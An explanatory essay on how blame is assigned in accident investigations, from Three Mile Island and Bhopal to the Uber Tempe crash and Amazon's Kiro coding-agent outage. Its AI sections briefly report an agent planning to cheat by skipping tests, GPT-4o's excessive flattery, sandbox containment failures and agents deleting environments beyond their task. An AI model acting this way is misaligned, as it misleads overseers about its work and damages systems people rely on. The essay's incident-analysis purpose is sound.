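# How causal blame is assigned in accounts of AI safety incidents

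## How accident investigators decide what caused an accident

AI safety incidents are events in which an AI system causes harm or gets past limits its developers set. Afterwards, the company usually publishes an explanation, and outside investigators, affected parties and commentators often publish rival ones. Some blame the AI model, some blame a person, such as a contractor who left an internet connection open during a test, and others blame the organisation that built the model, set the deadlines and decided how much checking to pay for. The answer matters because a company that blames a contractor will probably change its contractors or their checklists, while one that blames its model will try to change the model. Investigators of plane crashes, chemical leaks and reactor accidents have argued about the same choice for decades, and people who study AI incidents borrow heavily from their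 work.

An operator-error account explains an accident only by a mistake made by the person or team closest to the event, such as a control-room operator, a pilot or an on-call engineer. A systemic account also includes the design, incentives, management and oversight that made the mistake likely.

### Three Mile Island

Early on 28 March 1979, a relief valve at the Three Mile Island 2 nuclear plant in Pennsylvania opened to let off pressure, as it should, but then failed to close. Cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours. The valve's indicator light in the control room showed only that the signal to close had been sent, so the operators believed the valve was shut. An emergency system had started automatically and was pumping water into the reactor at 1,000 gallons a minute. The operators cut the flow to less than 100. They had learned to keep the water in the pressurizer,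 the tank that holds the coolant under pressure, at a set level, and they feared that the plant was "going solid", or filling up completely, when it was actually running short of water. Much of the reactor core was uncovered for long periods and severely damaged.

President Carter appointed the 12-member President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979), usually called the Kemeny Commission after its chairman, John Kemeny. Other investigators had already concluded that faulty equipment started the event but that the fundamental cause was "operator error". If the operators had left the emergency cooling on, they said, the plant would have had only a minor incident. The commission agreed with that statement but said it did not reach the fundamental causes, and went on to ask why trained operators had turned the cooling water down.

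The operators acted as they did partly because their training gave little attention to serious accidents, and partly because the written procedures were confusing enough to be read as instructions to do the wrong thing. The control room made matters worse. The commission's detailed findings describe more than 100 alarms going off in the early stages, with no way to suppress the unimportant ones. Some key indicators were on the back of the control panel. The printer that logged the alarms ran more than an hour behind events and at one point jammed. A control-room operator had complained to his superiors about the room after an incident in April 1978, but the utility had done nothing.

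The strongest evidence against blaming the Three Mile Island accident on operator error comes from an earlier incident at another plant. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, which had a reactor from the same supplier, Babcock & Wilcox. The operators there also interfered with the emergency cooling, apparently because they trusted the same reading of a rising water level. Since two crews made the same mistake from the same reading, one crew's carelessness is a poor explanation. Nothing serious followed at Davis-Besse because the reactor was running at only 9 percent power and a backup valve was shut about 20 minutes later. A senior engineer at Babcock & Wilcox then urged the company, 13 months before the Three Mile Island accident, to send operators clear instructions. An official at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, pointed out the same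 danger in January 1978. Neither the supplier nor the regulator warned the utilities.

The NRC also contributed to the accident. Its licensing reviews focused on the sudden break of a very large pipe, although a 1974 study commissioned by its predecessor had shown that small leaks were much more likely and could do the same damage.

The commission still called the operators' inappropriate action "the major factor" that turned an incident into a serious accident. A few lines later, it said it was convinced that an accident like Three Mile Island was "eventually inevitable". The two statements are compatible, since the first is about what made this incident serious and the second is about why an accident of this kind was going to happen at some point. "Inevitable" is a strong claim to base on one accident, but it has more support here than usual, because of Davis-Besse and because the 1974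 study's own figures implied that the industry should already have expected such an accident in its first 400 reactor-years.

### What the main theories would look for at the plant

The sociologist Charles Perrow made Three Mile Island a central case of his book *Normal Accidents* (1984). He argued that some accidents are "normal" in systems that have both interactive complexity and tight coupling, in that no amount of care will prevent them all. Interactive complexity means that the parts affect one another in ways the designers did not plan and the operators cannot see at the time. Tight coupling means that the system has so little slack that trouble in one part reaches the next before anyone can step in.

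A follower of Perrow would find plenty of small faults at Three Mile Island that combined into something nobody had rehearsed, including a stuck valve, a misleading light, and a water level that rose while the plant was losing water. Perrow's idea of tight coupling, in which one failure leads quickly to the next, fits less well. The leak went on for more than two hours, and the commission complained that slow accidents give people time to act but nobody had prepared them to use it. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2015), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, find that the key concepts in this debate are ambiguous and narrowly defined, and that participants often confuse reliability with safety. The difficulty of applying coupling to Three Mile Island looks like an example of that ambiguity.

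The psychologist James Reason gave the field its most widely used pair of terms in *Human error* (2000), which distinguishes a "person approach" from a "system approach". The person approach traces unsafe acts to forgetfulness, carelessness or recklessness, and its followers respond with retraining, new procedures, discipline and shaming. The system approach treats errors as consequences of upstream conditions, and its followers ask how and why the defences failed. Reason compares each layer of defence to a slice of Swiss cheese whose holes keep opening, closing and moving. In this model, an accident happens when holes in many slices line up for a moment. Some holes come from active failures, which are unsafe acts by people in direct contact with the system. Others come from latent conditions, which are weaknesses that designers, managers and procedure writers put into an organisation long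 before anything goes wrong.

In Reason's terms, throttling the emergency water was an active failure, and the latent conditions were the light wired to show a command, the badly arranged panel, the ambiguous procedures and the warnings that never reached the plant. He argued for spending effort on the latent conditions because the exact form of the next slip is hard to foresee, but someone can find and fix a badly wired light before it contributes to an accident. *To Err is Human* (Kohn, Corrigan and Donaldson, 2000) made the same case to American hospitals, arguing that blaming an individual leaves the contributing factors in place, so the same error is likely to recur.

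The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen studied how an organisation's working practices change over time. Workers try to save effort and their managers try to save money. Both pressures push daily practice towards the boundary of safe work, and since most steps in that direction cause no harm, nobody notices how close the boundary is. Rasmussen wrote that "a quite normal variation in somebody's behavior can then release an accident", in a passage quoted in *Engineering a Safer World*, a textbook by the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson.

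Leveson's example is the 1984 gas leak at the Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, which killed at least 2,000 people. The company and the Indian government both blamed a worker who washed out some pipes without the required safety disk in place (the company's lawyers later argued for sabotage). But to save money, managers had switched off the refrigeration unit that kept the chemical cool, and had accordingly raised the threshold of the temperature alarm from 11 to 20 degrees Celsius. They had also cut the maintenance and operating staff in half. Inserting the disk was a maintenance job, but the maintenance sheet did not mention it, and cost cuts had eliminated the post of the supervisor who should have overseen the washing. Leveson concludes that the worker was a minor and "somewhat irrelevant" player.

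Three Mile Island shows a milder form of drift. The commission described how, after many years without an injury to the public, the view that nuclear plants were safe enough "grew into a conviction", though its summary of causes does not mention cost-cutting. An investigator in Rasmussen's tradition would also point to the regulator's decision to waive a required test of some filters, and to the complaint about the control room that led to nothing.

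*A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* introduced Leveson's own theory, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), as a way to get beyond assigning blame. STAMP treats safety as a matter of control. Regulators, managers, staff and machines each keep the behaviour of something below them within safe limits, and they need feedback to do so. Losses happen when the controls fail to enforce those limits, even if every part works as designed. At Three Mile Island, an investigator using STAMP would draw the whole structure, from the NRC through the utility to the valve, and look for missing feedback. The valve light indicated only the command sent to the valve, not the valve's actual position. The regulator and the supplier learned about Davis-Besse but passed nothing down. In STAMP these are faults of the same type at different levels, a connection that cannot be made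 by attributing the accident to operator error.

CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory) is the investigation method that goes with STAMP. Joel Parker Henderson, in *Causal Analysis based on System Theory (CAST)*, a summary of Leveson's handbook, gives five steps:

1. Assemble the basic information: the boundary of the system, the loss, the hazard behind it, the limits that should have prevented the hazard, and the events, told without blame or conclusions.
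2. Draw the control structure that existed to prevent this kind of hazard.
3. Examine each part of the structure to learn why it did not prevent the loss, including what the people in it believed and why their actions seemed right to them.
4. Look for flaws in the structure as a whole, such as poor communication, weak safety culture, economic pressure or changes over time.
5. Recommend changes, make named people responsible for them, and check later whether they worked.

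The third step takes up most of an analysis. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST* works through the crash of Comair flight 5191, whose pilots took off from the wrong runway at Lexington, Kentucky, in 2006. It first lists the pilots' unsafe actions. They did not check the runway signs or compare their compass with the runway heading, and they chatted when the rules required silence. It then describes their beliefs and circumstances. Construction had changed the taxi route, and their chart did not show the change. The airport had faxed a notice of it to the airline, which left it off their flight papers. It was dark, and the pilots were short of sleep. The analysis then examines the airline, the chart maker, the airport, the lone controller in the tower and the Federal Aviation Administration in the same way. The airport authority, for example, believed that passing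 its federal inspections meant the airport was safe.

Other methods are also widely used. *What do applications of system thinking analysis methods tell us about accident causation* (2019) counts four popular ones, including CAST and Rasmussen's AcciMap, which maps contributing factors across the levels of a system, from government down to equipment. Users of these methods disagree about many things. Leveson's school, for instance, regards the Swiss cheese model as another chain of events. But they share the view, set out by the safety researcher Sidney Dekker in his handbook on human error, *The Field Guide* (2017), that an accident has no root cause, only several factors, each necessary and none sufficient without the rest. Dekker calls the opposite view the "bad apple theory".

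### Hindsight

Everyone who reviews an accident knows how it ended, and this distorts their judgment through hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more foreseeable once it is known. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff reported the classic test in a 1975 paper, reprinted as *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003). He gave students a short account of a little-known war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and asked how likely each of four outcomes had been. Students who did not know the result gave a British victory a 33.8% chance on average, while those told that the British had won gave it 57.2%. Students falsely told that the Gurkhas had won gave that outcome 38.4%, compared with 21.3% among those told no result. Across four such stories, the reported outcome seemed more likely in all 24 comparisons, by 10.8 percentage points on average.

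The students also changed their minds about which facts mattered. Those who believed the British had won rated it highly relevant that British officers had "learned caution only after sharp reverses", while those who believed the Gurkhas had won thought it rather unimportant. In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer as they would have without knowing the ending. They mostly could not, and the inflation shrank only to 9.2 points.

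Later replications have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists one success and two failures. Chen and colleagues repeated the second experiment in 2021 with 890 people and found a medium-sized effect (0.60 standard deviations). Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, repeated it with 431 people in Brazil and found almost no effect (0.12). The other failure, from 2024, also looked at depressive symptoms and reports its result in almost the same words as the Brazilian study, so the two may not be independent. A large body of other work supports the bias, however. Fischhoff's own review, *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), reports it in many experimental and real settings. The review adds that warning people about the bias has no discernible effect, though helping them reconstruct how things looked beforehand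 might. The bias is probably real, but the famous percentages are a better guide to its direction than to its size.

Hindsight bias affects systemic accounts of accidents as well as those that blame operators. Writers on safety usually raise it in defence of operators, and rightly, since anyone who knows that the core was drying out will find it baffling that the crew turned down the water. The Babcock & Wilcox engineer's memo likewise looks prophetic today, but in 1978 it was one of many concerns sent to busy people. A reviewer who calls its recipients negligent may be making the same mistake about managers that others made about operators. Davis-Besse is better evidence than the memo because the same error actually occurred there.

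### Where the search for causes ends

Any cause has causes of its own, so every investigation must stop somewhere. The reason for stopping there, stated or not, is called a stop rule. Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* lists the common ones. Investigators stop when they reach an event of a familiar type, a departure from a standard, or the first thing they feel able to correct. They also stop when the information runs out, when the answer is politically acceptable, or when they reach a person, because it is hard to trace causes back "through" a human being. Several of these rules lead investigators to stop at the operator, which may explain the often repeated figure that pilot error causes 70 to 80 percent of aircraft accidents. Leveson notes that people who know less about an accident are more likely to attribute it to the operator.

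Ending the search for causes too early can lead to more deaths. In June 1972, a cargo door of an American Airlines DC-10 opened in flight over Windsor, Ontario. Part of the cabin floor collapsed, damaging the control cables that ran through it. The pilot, who had taught himself to fly the plane using only its engines, landed safely. Federal investigators and engineers at a subcontractor recommended changes to the aircraft. The manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, blamed the baggage handler who had closed the door and made only a fix to keep handlers from forcing it. But a door that was closed incorrectly could look properly shut from outside. In March 1974, the same failure occurred on a full Turkish Airlines DC-10 near Paris, and 346 people died. McDonnell Douglas again blamed the ground crew, but this time the regulator ordered changes to every DC-10.

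The investigator's theory of how accidents happen matters as much as the stop rule. Jonas Lundberg, Carl Rollenhagen and Erik Hollnagel compared eight accident investigation manuals in 2009 and summarised the result as "what-you-look-for-is-what-you-find". Each manual is based on a theory of accidents that directs investigators towards some causes and away from others. The 1995 crash of an American Airlines Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia, shows how many causes an investigator can choose from. A pilot typed "R" into the flight computer when he needed "ROZO", and the plane turned towards the mountains. Leveson lists seven plausible explanations for that keystroke, including the pilot's hurry, charts and a computer that used different names for the same beacon, and the lack of any international standard for navigation databases.

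### Blameless reviews and the objections to them

Software engineers have a version of the system approach called the blameless postmortem, an incident review that looks for causes without punishing the people involved. It spread in the 2010s, helped by a 2012 essay by John Allspaw of the online marketplace Etsy and by Google's 2016 book on running large computer services. The team writes a timeline, lists contributing causes and names who is responsible for each repair. The argument for withholding punishment is close to Reason's argument about reporting. Managers learn where errors are likely only if staff describe their own mistakes, and an engineer who expects punishment for typing the wrong command will leave it out of the account. A blameless review can still be shallow, because the team that had the outage often writes it and can assign repairs only to itself. A software engineer writing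 at Entropic Thoughts complains that shallow analyses end in "papering over symptoms", and recommends CAST as the deeper alternative. In older industries too, regulators still have concerns about organisations' ability to learn from incidents, according to the Energy Institute's *Reporting, investigating and learning from incidents, accidents and events* (2026).

Critics of systemic accounts worry most that if training, design, procedures and regulation all contributed to an accident, nobody will have to answer for it. The consumer advocate Ralph Nader made roughly this criticism of the Kemeny report in *Assessment of J. Kemeny's Report*, complaining that the commission had written carefully to avoid clear answers and pointing out how relieved the nuclear industry was. Thomas Pigford, a member of the commission, raised a different concern in *Supplemental View by Thomas H. Pigford*. He generally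 agreed with the other commissioners but thought that their stress on people had obscured an important fact about the plant's safety. He still called the errors of operators and supervisors "very crucial".

Nader's charge is only partly right. The commission attributed the shortcomings to the utility, the equipment suppliers and the NRC, and it described who had received which warning. That is more responsibility than the operator-error account assigns, and it falls on people with more power to change things. Leveson's school answers that blame is for the courts and that mixing it with investigation ruins the investigation. After the Cali crash, a jury assigned 75 percent of the fault to American Airlines, 17 percent to the company that supplied the navigation data and 8 percent to the maker of the flight computer. Leveson finds such percentages arbitrary and useless for prevention. Still,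 her school's answer works only where a court or regulator takes up the question of fault. Nader's concern remains valid where nobody does, because the blameless account is then the final one.

Another objection is that the list of causes has no natural end. Leveson's own list for Bhopal includes agricultural policy and the reasons for making such a dangerous chemical in India. Systemic investigators reply that the purpose of the investigation limits the list. Investigators using CAST first define a boundary and a hazard, then ask only why the controls on that hazard failed. This lets others see and dispute the rule for when to stop, but somebody still has to choose that rule. A systemic account can also stop somewhere convenient, such as at "culture", which is shared so widely that no one in particular has to repair it.

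Reason accepts that some unsafe acts are egregious, but he writes that the vast majority are not, and he cites a study of aviation maintenance in which some 90% of quality lapses were judged blameless. The usual answer for the rest is a "just culture", meaning an organisation whose members share an understanding of which acts are blameless and which are blameworthy. David Marx, who wrote the maintenance study, later popularised a three-way sorting in which managers console a person who made a slip, coach one who drifted into a risky habit without seeing the risk, and punish one who saw a serious risk and ignored it without good reason. A common check is the substitution test: would another person with the same training have done the same in the same situation? The Davis-Besse incident comes close to being such a test of the Three Mile Island crew, and they pass. Someone still has to decide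 which acts are blameworthy, and an employer that decides this after its own accident has an interest in the outcome.

### What changes when the system is an AI model

AI developers test what a model can do and what it tends to do before they release it, and often while they are training it. They usually run these tests in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that should let the model reach only certain files, programs and machines. Many of the tests use agents, which are models set up to take many actions in a row with software tools. To measure hacking skill, developers borrow capture the flag, a format from security competitions. The organisers hide a piece of text, the flag, inside a deliberately vulnerable computer system, and the contestant scores by breaking in and reading it. A model in such a test is instructed to attack, and the sandbox is there to confine the attack to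 the practice target. A containment failure occurs when a model reaches or changes a system that its developers meant to keep out of its reach.

Accident investigators have traditionally looked for causes among people, equipment and organisations. The US Air Force blamed most of its plane crashes on pilots until it began building ballistic missiles, which had no pilots and often exploded. Leveson writes that it only then started to treat safety as a property of the whole system. An AI agent raises a different problem because it replaces the human operator with something that also selects actions. Unlike a relief valve, which can stick open or shut, an agent picks its next step from an enormous range, partly according to tendencies it acquired in training, and it may pick one that nobody asked for. A model-focused account treats the way the agent selects its actions as the main cause.

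*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) cites a case in which a user gave an agent remote access to a computer and the agent made changes that left the machine unusable. Possible explanations are that the user gave too much access, that the agent went further than its task required, and that whoever built the setup should have made the agent ask first. All three may be true. The paper sorts the causes of such incidents into system factors (training data, learning methods, standing instructions and the code around the model), contextual factors (the task, the tools and the information available) and cognitive errors, meaning failures in how the agent observes, understands, decides or acts. It places cognitive errors closest to the incident and treats them as products of the other two. On that view, an account that stops at the model's bad decision leaves out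 what led to it, as does a crash report that stops at the pilot's error.

The comparison between models and pilots has limits. A careless pilot flies one plane at a time, but every copy of a model has the same tendencies, so a finding that the model caused an incident can apply to thousands of future cases. A model also has no career to protect, so Reason's argument for leniency toward people who report their errors does not obviously apply. Investigators can also run a model through the same situation a hundred times, which nobody could do with the crew at Three Mile Island.

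Tracing causes back through a model is still hard, much as it is with a human. When an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering in April 2025, the company could offer only a hypothesis about which training changes had combined to cause it. The best evidence is often the logs of what an agent did and its chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before it acts or answers. In one OpenAI evaluation, an agent wrote in its chain of thought that it planned to cheat by skipping the tests of its code. Developers hold these records, and public databases of AI incidents usually lack them because they rely on voluntary reports, as Ezell and colleagues point out. Outsiders therefore often cannot investigate beyond the company's account.

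## The 2018 Uber test-car death in Tempe

In at least one death involving an AI system, outsiders learned much more than the company's account offered. On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The car belonged to Uber's self-driving unit. A paid test driver, Rafaela Vasquez, sat at the wheel to take over if the software failed.

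The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, investigated the crash. Congress has authorized it to subpoena witnesses and records, but not to enforce its recommendations. The board adopted its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), 20 months after the crash.

Uber, Volvo and Arizona's transport department all took part in the investigation. Much of the data came from Uber, but the investigators checked Uber's logs against the recorders Volvo had built into the car. Vasquez told them that her personal phone had been in her purse and that she was using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's logs showed no such use. Records that police obtained from streaming services showed her account playing a television show for the whole drive.

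### From detection to impact

The car first detected Herzberg when she was about 350 feet ahead. The software tracked her until the crash but never recognised her as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Software | Test driver |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Labels Herzberg a vehicle, outside the car's path | |
| 5.2 | Labels her an unknown object, standing still | |
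| 4.2 | Labels her a vehicle, standing still | |
| 3.9 | Predicts that this "vehicle" will drive along the next lane | |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and unknown object | |
| 2.6 | Labels her a bicycle, standing still | |
| 2.5 | Predicts that the bicycle will ride along the next lane | |
| 1.5 | Labels her an unknown object, partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around her | |
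| 1.2 | Labels her a bicycle directly ahead, too late to steer around, and holds off braking for one second | |
| About 1 | | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alarm and plans a gradual slowdown | |
| 0.02 | | Takes the wheel, at 39 mph |
| 0.7 after impact | | Brakes |

The changing labels were so harmful because the software discarded an object's past positions each time its label changed. It then could not work out how the object was moving, so it repeatedly treated a woman walking across the road as stationary. Uber had also not designed the software to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk, although its test drivers routinely encountered them and its own training course prepared drivers for this.

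Uber deliberately built in the one-second hold on braking because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. When avoiding a crash required very hard braking, the software waited while it rechecked the hazard or the driver took over. Nothing alerted the driver that the wait had begun. When it ended, the software braked hard only if that could still prevent the crash. Otherwise it sounded an alarm and slowed the car gently, although hard braking would have made the impact less severe.

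The Volvo's own emergency braking system could detect pedestrians, but Uber had set it to switch off whenever the self-driving software was on, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands. The investigators found no mechanical fault in the car, and the software reported no failures. The crash illustrates Leveson's point that a loss can happen when every part works as designed.

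### The test driver and her employer

While the car was moving on public roads, Vasquez spent 34 percent of the time looking down towards the centre console, where she had put her phone. One of those looks lasted 26.5 seconds and happened on the same stretch of road where the car hit Herzberg a lap later.

She told police that Herzberg "came out of nowhere", according to the television station KTNV. Investigators calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start reacting and could have prevented the crash. The dashcam video seems to support her account, since Herzberg becomes visible on it only about two seconds before impact, but investigators who visited the site at the same time of night could see considerably further than the camera had. Their calculation allowed for a bend just before the site, where even a careful driver might have been looking elsewhere,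 so hindsight is less likely to have biased it.

Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and one to log what the software did. It then gave both jobs to one person. Uber said that a new tablet had made the logging easier and that the change let it run more cars. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, including General Motors' affiliate Cruise, used two people.

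Every car had a camera facing the driver, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings, and usually only after someone had reported a possible breach of the rules. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's recordings before the crash. She had received a performance award for the last quarter of 2017. Despite this limited checking, Uber caught 18 drivers breaking its phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018. The penalty was supposed to be dismissal, but Uber fired nine and retrained the other nine.

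Those 18 drivers are relevant to the substitution test, which is whether someone else would have done the same. Uber employed 254 test drivers in Tempe alone, so most of them may have obeyed the rule, but Uber hardly checked, so it would have missed many who broke it. Research in aviation and other fields also suggests the problem was foreseeable. People become worse at watching a machine as it becomes more reliable, an effect called automation complacency. Vasquez had completed this route 73 times in self-driving mode.

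Uber's self-driving unit had more than 1,000 staff but no safety division and no dedicated safety manager. The head of operations, who had no experience in safety management, also managed safety. In Reason's terms, these gaps and the decision to put one person in each car were latent conditions.

### What "probable cause" means

NTSB reports give a probable cause, followed by contributing factors. In Tempe, the board found that the probable cause was the test driver's failure to monitor the driving environment and the software, because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. Three contributing factors were Uber's inadequate risk assessment, its ineffective oversight of drivers and its lack of measures against automation complacency. The board attributed all three to Uber's "inadequate safety culture". The other two were Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired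 by drugs, and the Arizona transport department's insufficient oversight of testing.

Read alone, the first of these sentences attributes the crash to operator error. But the order of the sentences does not rank legal fault. Under the NTSB's rules, its investigations do not determine anyone's rights or liabilities, and federal law keeps its reports out of civil suits for damages. The order also poorly reflects what the board wanted changed. The board addressed its six recommendations to the federal vehicle regulator, the state of Arizona, an association of state vehicle officials and Uber, and none was about punishing inattentive drivers.

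The order seems mostly to reflect who was closest to the crash. Vasquez was the last person who could have prevented it, and the board concluded that an attentive driver probably would have avoided it or made it less severe. But the same reasoning applies to Uber's decisions. Volvo simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's walk with its own emergency braking switched on. The car missed her in 17 of them and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed perfect sensors and had an interest in defending its product, but the British firm Thatcham Research restaged the crash with a dummy and found that the car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly. If either an attentive driver or a working emergency brake would probably have saved Herzberg, calling one the cause and the other a contributing factor is largely a convention.

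Habit may also play a part. In testimony to the Senate, the NTSB linked the large majority of US road deaths directly to human error before it turned to the Tempe findings. But in a statement attached to the report, the board's vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, applied the term "automation complacency" to Uber's managers as well as to Vasquez, because they had stopped putting a second person in the car when the tests seemed to be going well.

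### The criminal case and the moral crumple zone

The NTSB leaves blame to the courts, and the criminal courts dealt only with Vasquez. In March 2019, eight months before the board adopted its report, an Arizona county prosecutor found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. Uber had settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter within two weeks of the crash, so no jury heard their claim.

In 2020 prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, a felony that carries at least a year in prison. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment instead, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, as Newsday (2023) reported. Under the plea deal, the offence becomes a misdemeanour if she completes the probation. The plea settled only whether Vasquez had committed a crime, but Gizmodo's *Human Pleads Guilty in First Ever Self-Driving Pedestrian Death* treated it as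 settling the long debate over who was to blame, and concluded that it was the human. The prosecutor's decision about Uber does not contradict the NTSB, since a company's poor management can contribute to a death without being criminal.

Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) describes how people may wrongly blame someone who had limited control over an automated system. While a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, a moral crumple zone protects the technology "at the expense of the nearest human operator", in the words of EPIC, an organisation that promotes ethnography. This can happen without anyone intending it.

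Vasquez fits the description only partly. The control-room operators at Three Mile Island, one of Elish's cases, made a mistake that their training had encouraged, but Vasquez knowingly broke a rule for most of an hour and had a working steering wheel and brake pedal. Her control over the car was not very limited, and she deserved some of the blame.

Vasquez had far less control over the conditions of her job. Uber had made her the main safeguard in an emergency, but the software warned her only a fifth of a second before impact. Uber had also left her alone with a task that people do badly, and had not checked whether she was doing it. Elish's idea fits the criminal case better than it fits the NTSB report, which found plenty of fault with Uber. Vasquez deserved some punishment, but she was the only one convicted. However, Uber's self-driving program was also harmed. Arizona's governor suspended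 Uber's permission to test there, Uber closed its Tempe operation, and in December 2020 it agreed to sell the whole self-driving unit to a rival, Aurora.

### Recommendations and crash reporting

Uber made most of its changes before the NTSB finished its investigation. It put a second person back in each car and installed cameras that alert the driver and a supervisor when the driver looks away for several seconds. It also kept Volvo's emergency braking on, removed the one-second hold and set up a separate safety department. The NTSB asked Uber to finish its formal safety management system. Uber expected this to take until 2024 but sold its self-driving unit before then.

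The board wanted Arizona to make companies apply for permission to test and to have experts review their safety plans. Arizona had not changed its requirements when the report came out, and other companies could still test there as Uber had. Pennsylvania, where Uber also tested, had drawn on the Tempe crash in its 2018 guidance, which asked for either a second person in the car or extra driver training for tests above 25 mph.

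The board also asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle regulator, to require a safety self-assessment from every company testing self-driving cars on public roads, and to evaluate each one. Only 16 companies had submitted one voluntarily, while 62 held testing permits in California alone. NHTSA (2020) answered the board in writing but left the self-assessments voluntary.

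NHTSA began requiring crash reports in 2021. The order in force in 2026, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect in June 2025 and runs for three years from its issue that April. Named companies must report a crash within five days if it killed someone, sent someone to hospital, set off an air bag or involved a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For self-driving cars, the five-day deadline also applies if any vehicle needed towing, and companies must report less serious crashes monthly, generally if the damage exceeds $1,000. Fines can reach $27,874 a day for each violation.

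The order applies if the software was on at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash. Without this rule, a company could argue that a human had been driving in a crash like the one in Tempe, where Vasquez switched the software off when she grabbed the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact.

These reports are much less thorough than an NTSB investigation. According to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the agency publishes what companies submit without rewriting it, and a company can ask to keep its narrative of the crash confidential. Companies do not have to report how many miles their cars drive, so nobody can calculate crash rates from the reports alone. Unless NHTSA investigates a possible defect or the NTSB investigates the crash, the public record may contain little about the causes beyond the company's version.

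In 2025, the advocacy group Consumer Reports welcomed the decision to keep the reporting programme, but complained that the new version dropped some requirements and did little about companies that fail to report. Its response to NHTSA's request for comments on extending and modifying the programme, *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*, called mandatory reporting essential. Federal rules may soon also cover how self-driving vehicles behave on the road. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported in July that the Trump administration was developing such safety requirements.

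## Amazon's Kiro outage and other damage by coding agents

When a coding agent breaks a company's software, no agency like the NTSB investigates, so the public learns the cause from the companies involved, their staff and customers, and journalists. In December 2025, a service for tracking spending on Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, stopped working for customers in parts of mainland China. Two months later, the Financial Times reported in *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* that the outage began after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes, and that Amazon blamed user error.

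### What happened, and who said so

Four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that the interruption lasted 13 hours and that the agent had decided to "delete and recreate the environment" the service ran on. A senior AWS employee said engineers had let AI agents work without intervening in this outage and an earlier one, and called both "small but entirely foreseeable". Hindsight bias can make an outage seem foreseeable, but the earlier outage gives the employee's claim some support.

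Amazon published a rebuttal the next day, attributing the interruption to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". The wrong setting was in a role, a set of AWS permissions that a person or program can take on. Amazon called the event extremely limited because it affected only the spending tracker, Cost Explorer, in one of 39 regions, and no customer had asked about it. It was much smaller than the AWS outage of October 2025, which took ChatGPT offline.

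Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted the environment, as TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* pointed out. The claim that it did therefore rests on anonymous sources, although Amazon disputed the article in some detail and could easily have denied the deletion.

Amazon also denied that the earlier outage, which employees linked to another of its AI tools, Amazon Q Developer, affected AWS. It had told the Financial Times that both incidents were user error and that the earlier one did not affect a customer-facing AWS service. In its rebuttal, Amazon then called the claim of a second event affecting AWS "entirely false", and a spokesperson told GeekWire that the earlier incident had happened elsewhere in Amazon.

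### The argument that any tool could have done it

Amazon's main argument was that the same problem "could occur with any developer tool (AI powered or not) or manual action". This is a good argument, because if a role allows its holder to delete a live service, a tired engineer, a badly written script and an AI agent can all delete it. Narrowing the role protects the service from all three without anyone having to predict what a model will do. Retraining the model would not stop a faulty script from deleting the service. Amazon also told the Financial Times that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but it gave no figures.

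An investigator who uses Reason's approach could accept most of that, because a role with too many permissions is a good example of a latent condition. But "user error" is an odd name for it, because the user may not have created it. Amazon said that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected", which suggests that the engineer may not have known about them. Amazon has not said who granted them, so "user error" could refer to the engineer who ran Kiro, to whoever set up the role, or to both.

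The changes also lacked review by a second person. Employees told the Financial Times that Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of the person using them and gave the tools the same permissions as that person. They said a second person would normally have to approve such changes, but the engineers in these two cases did not need anyone's approval. Afterwards, Amazon required peer review for access to production, the live systems that customers use, and added staff training. These sensible fixes would also help against human mistakes, which is consistent with Amazon's argument. But they suggest that the missing review was part of the cause, and a company decides whether to require such review.

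Amazon advises its customers to look for deeper causes than its press statement gave. AWS's *Why you should develop a correction of error (COE)* describes the company's method of reviewing incidents, in which reviewers keep asking why and, if they arrive at "human error", ask why the error was possible. AWS's *REL12-BP02 Perform post-incident analysis* warns against identifying only human errors without adding training or automation to prevent them. Amazon did add training and a new check, so its unpublished internal review probably went further than its public statement. The public still does not know why the role was too broad or why nobody else had to approve the change.

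Surfing Complexity's *Why I don't like "Correction of Error"* (2025) objects that people who look for errors overlook unexpected interactions between parts of a system, so even a thorough review of this kind can miss them. For example, an agent that proposed deletion might have done no harm if its permissions had been narrow, or if they had been broad but a second reviewer had checked its work.

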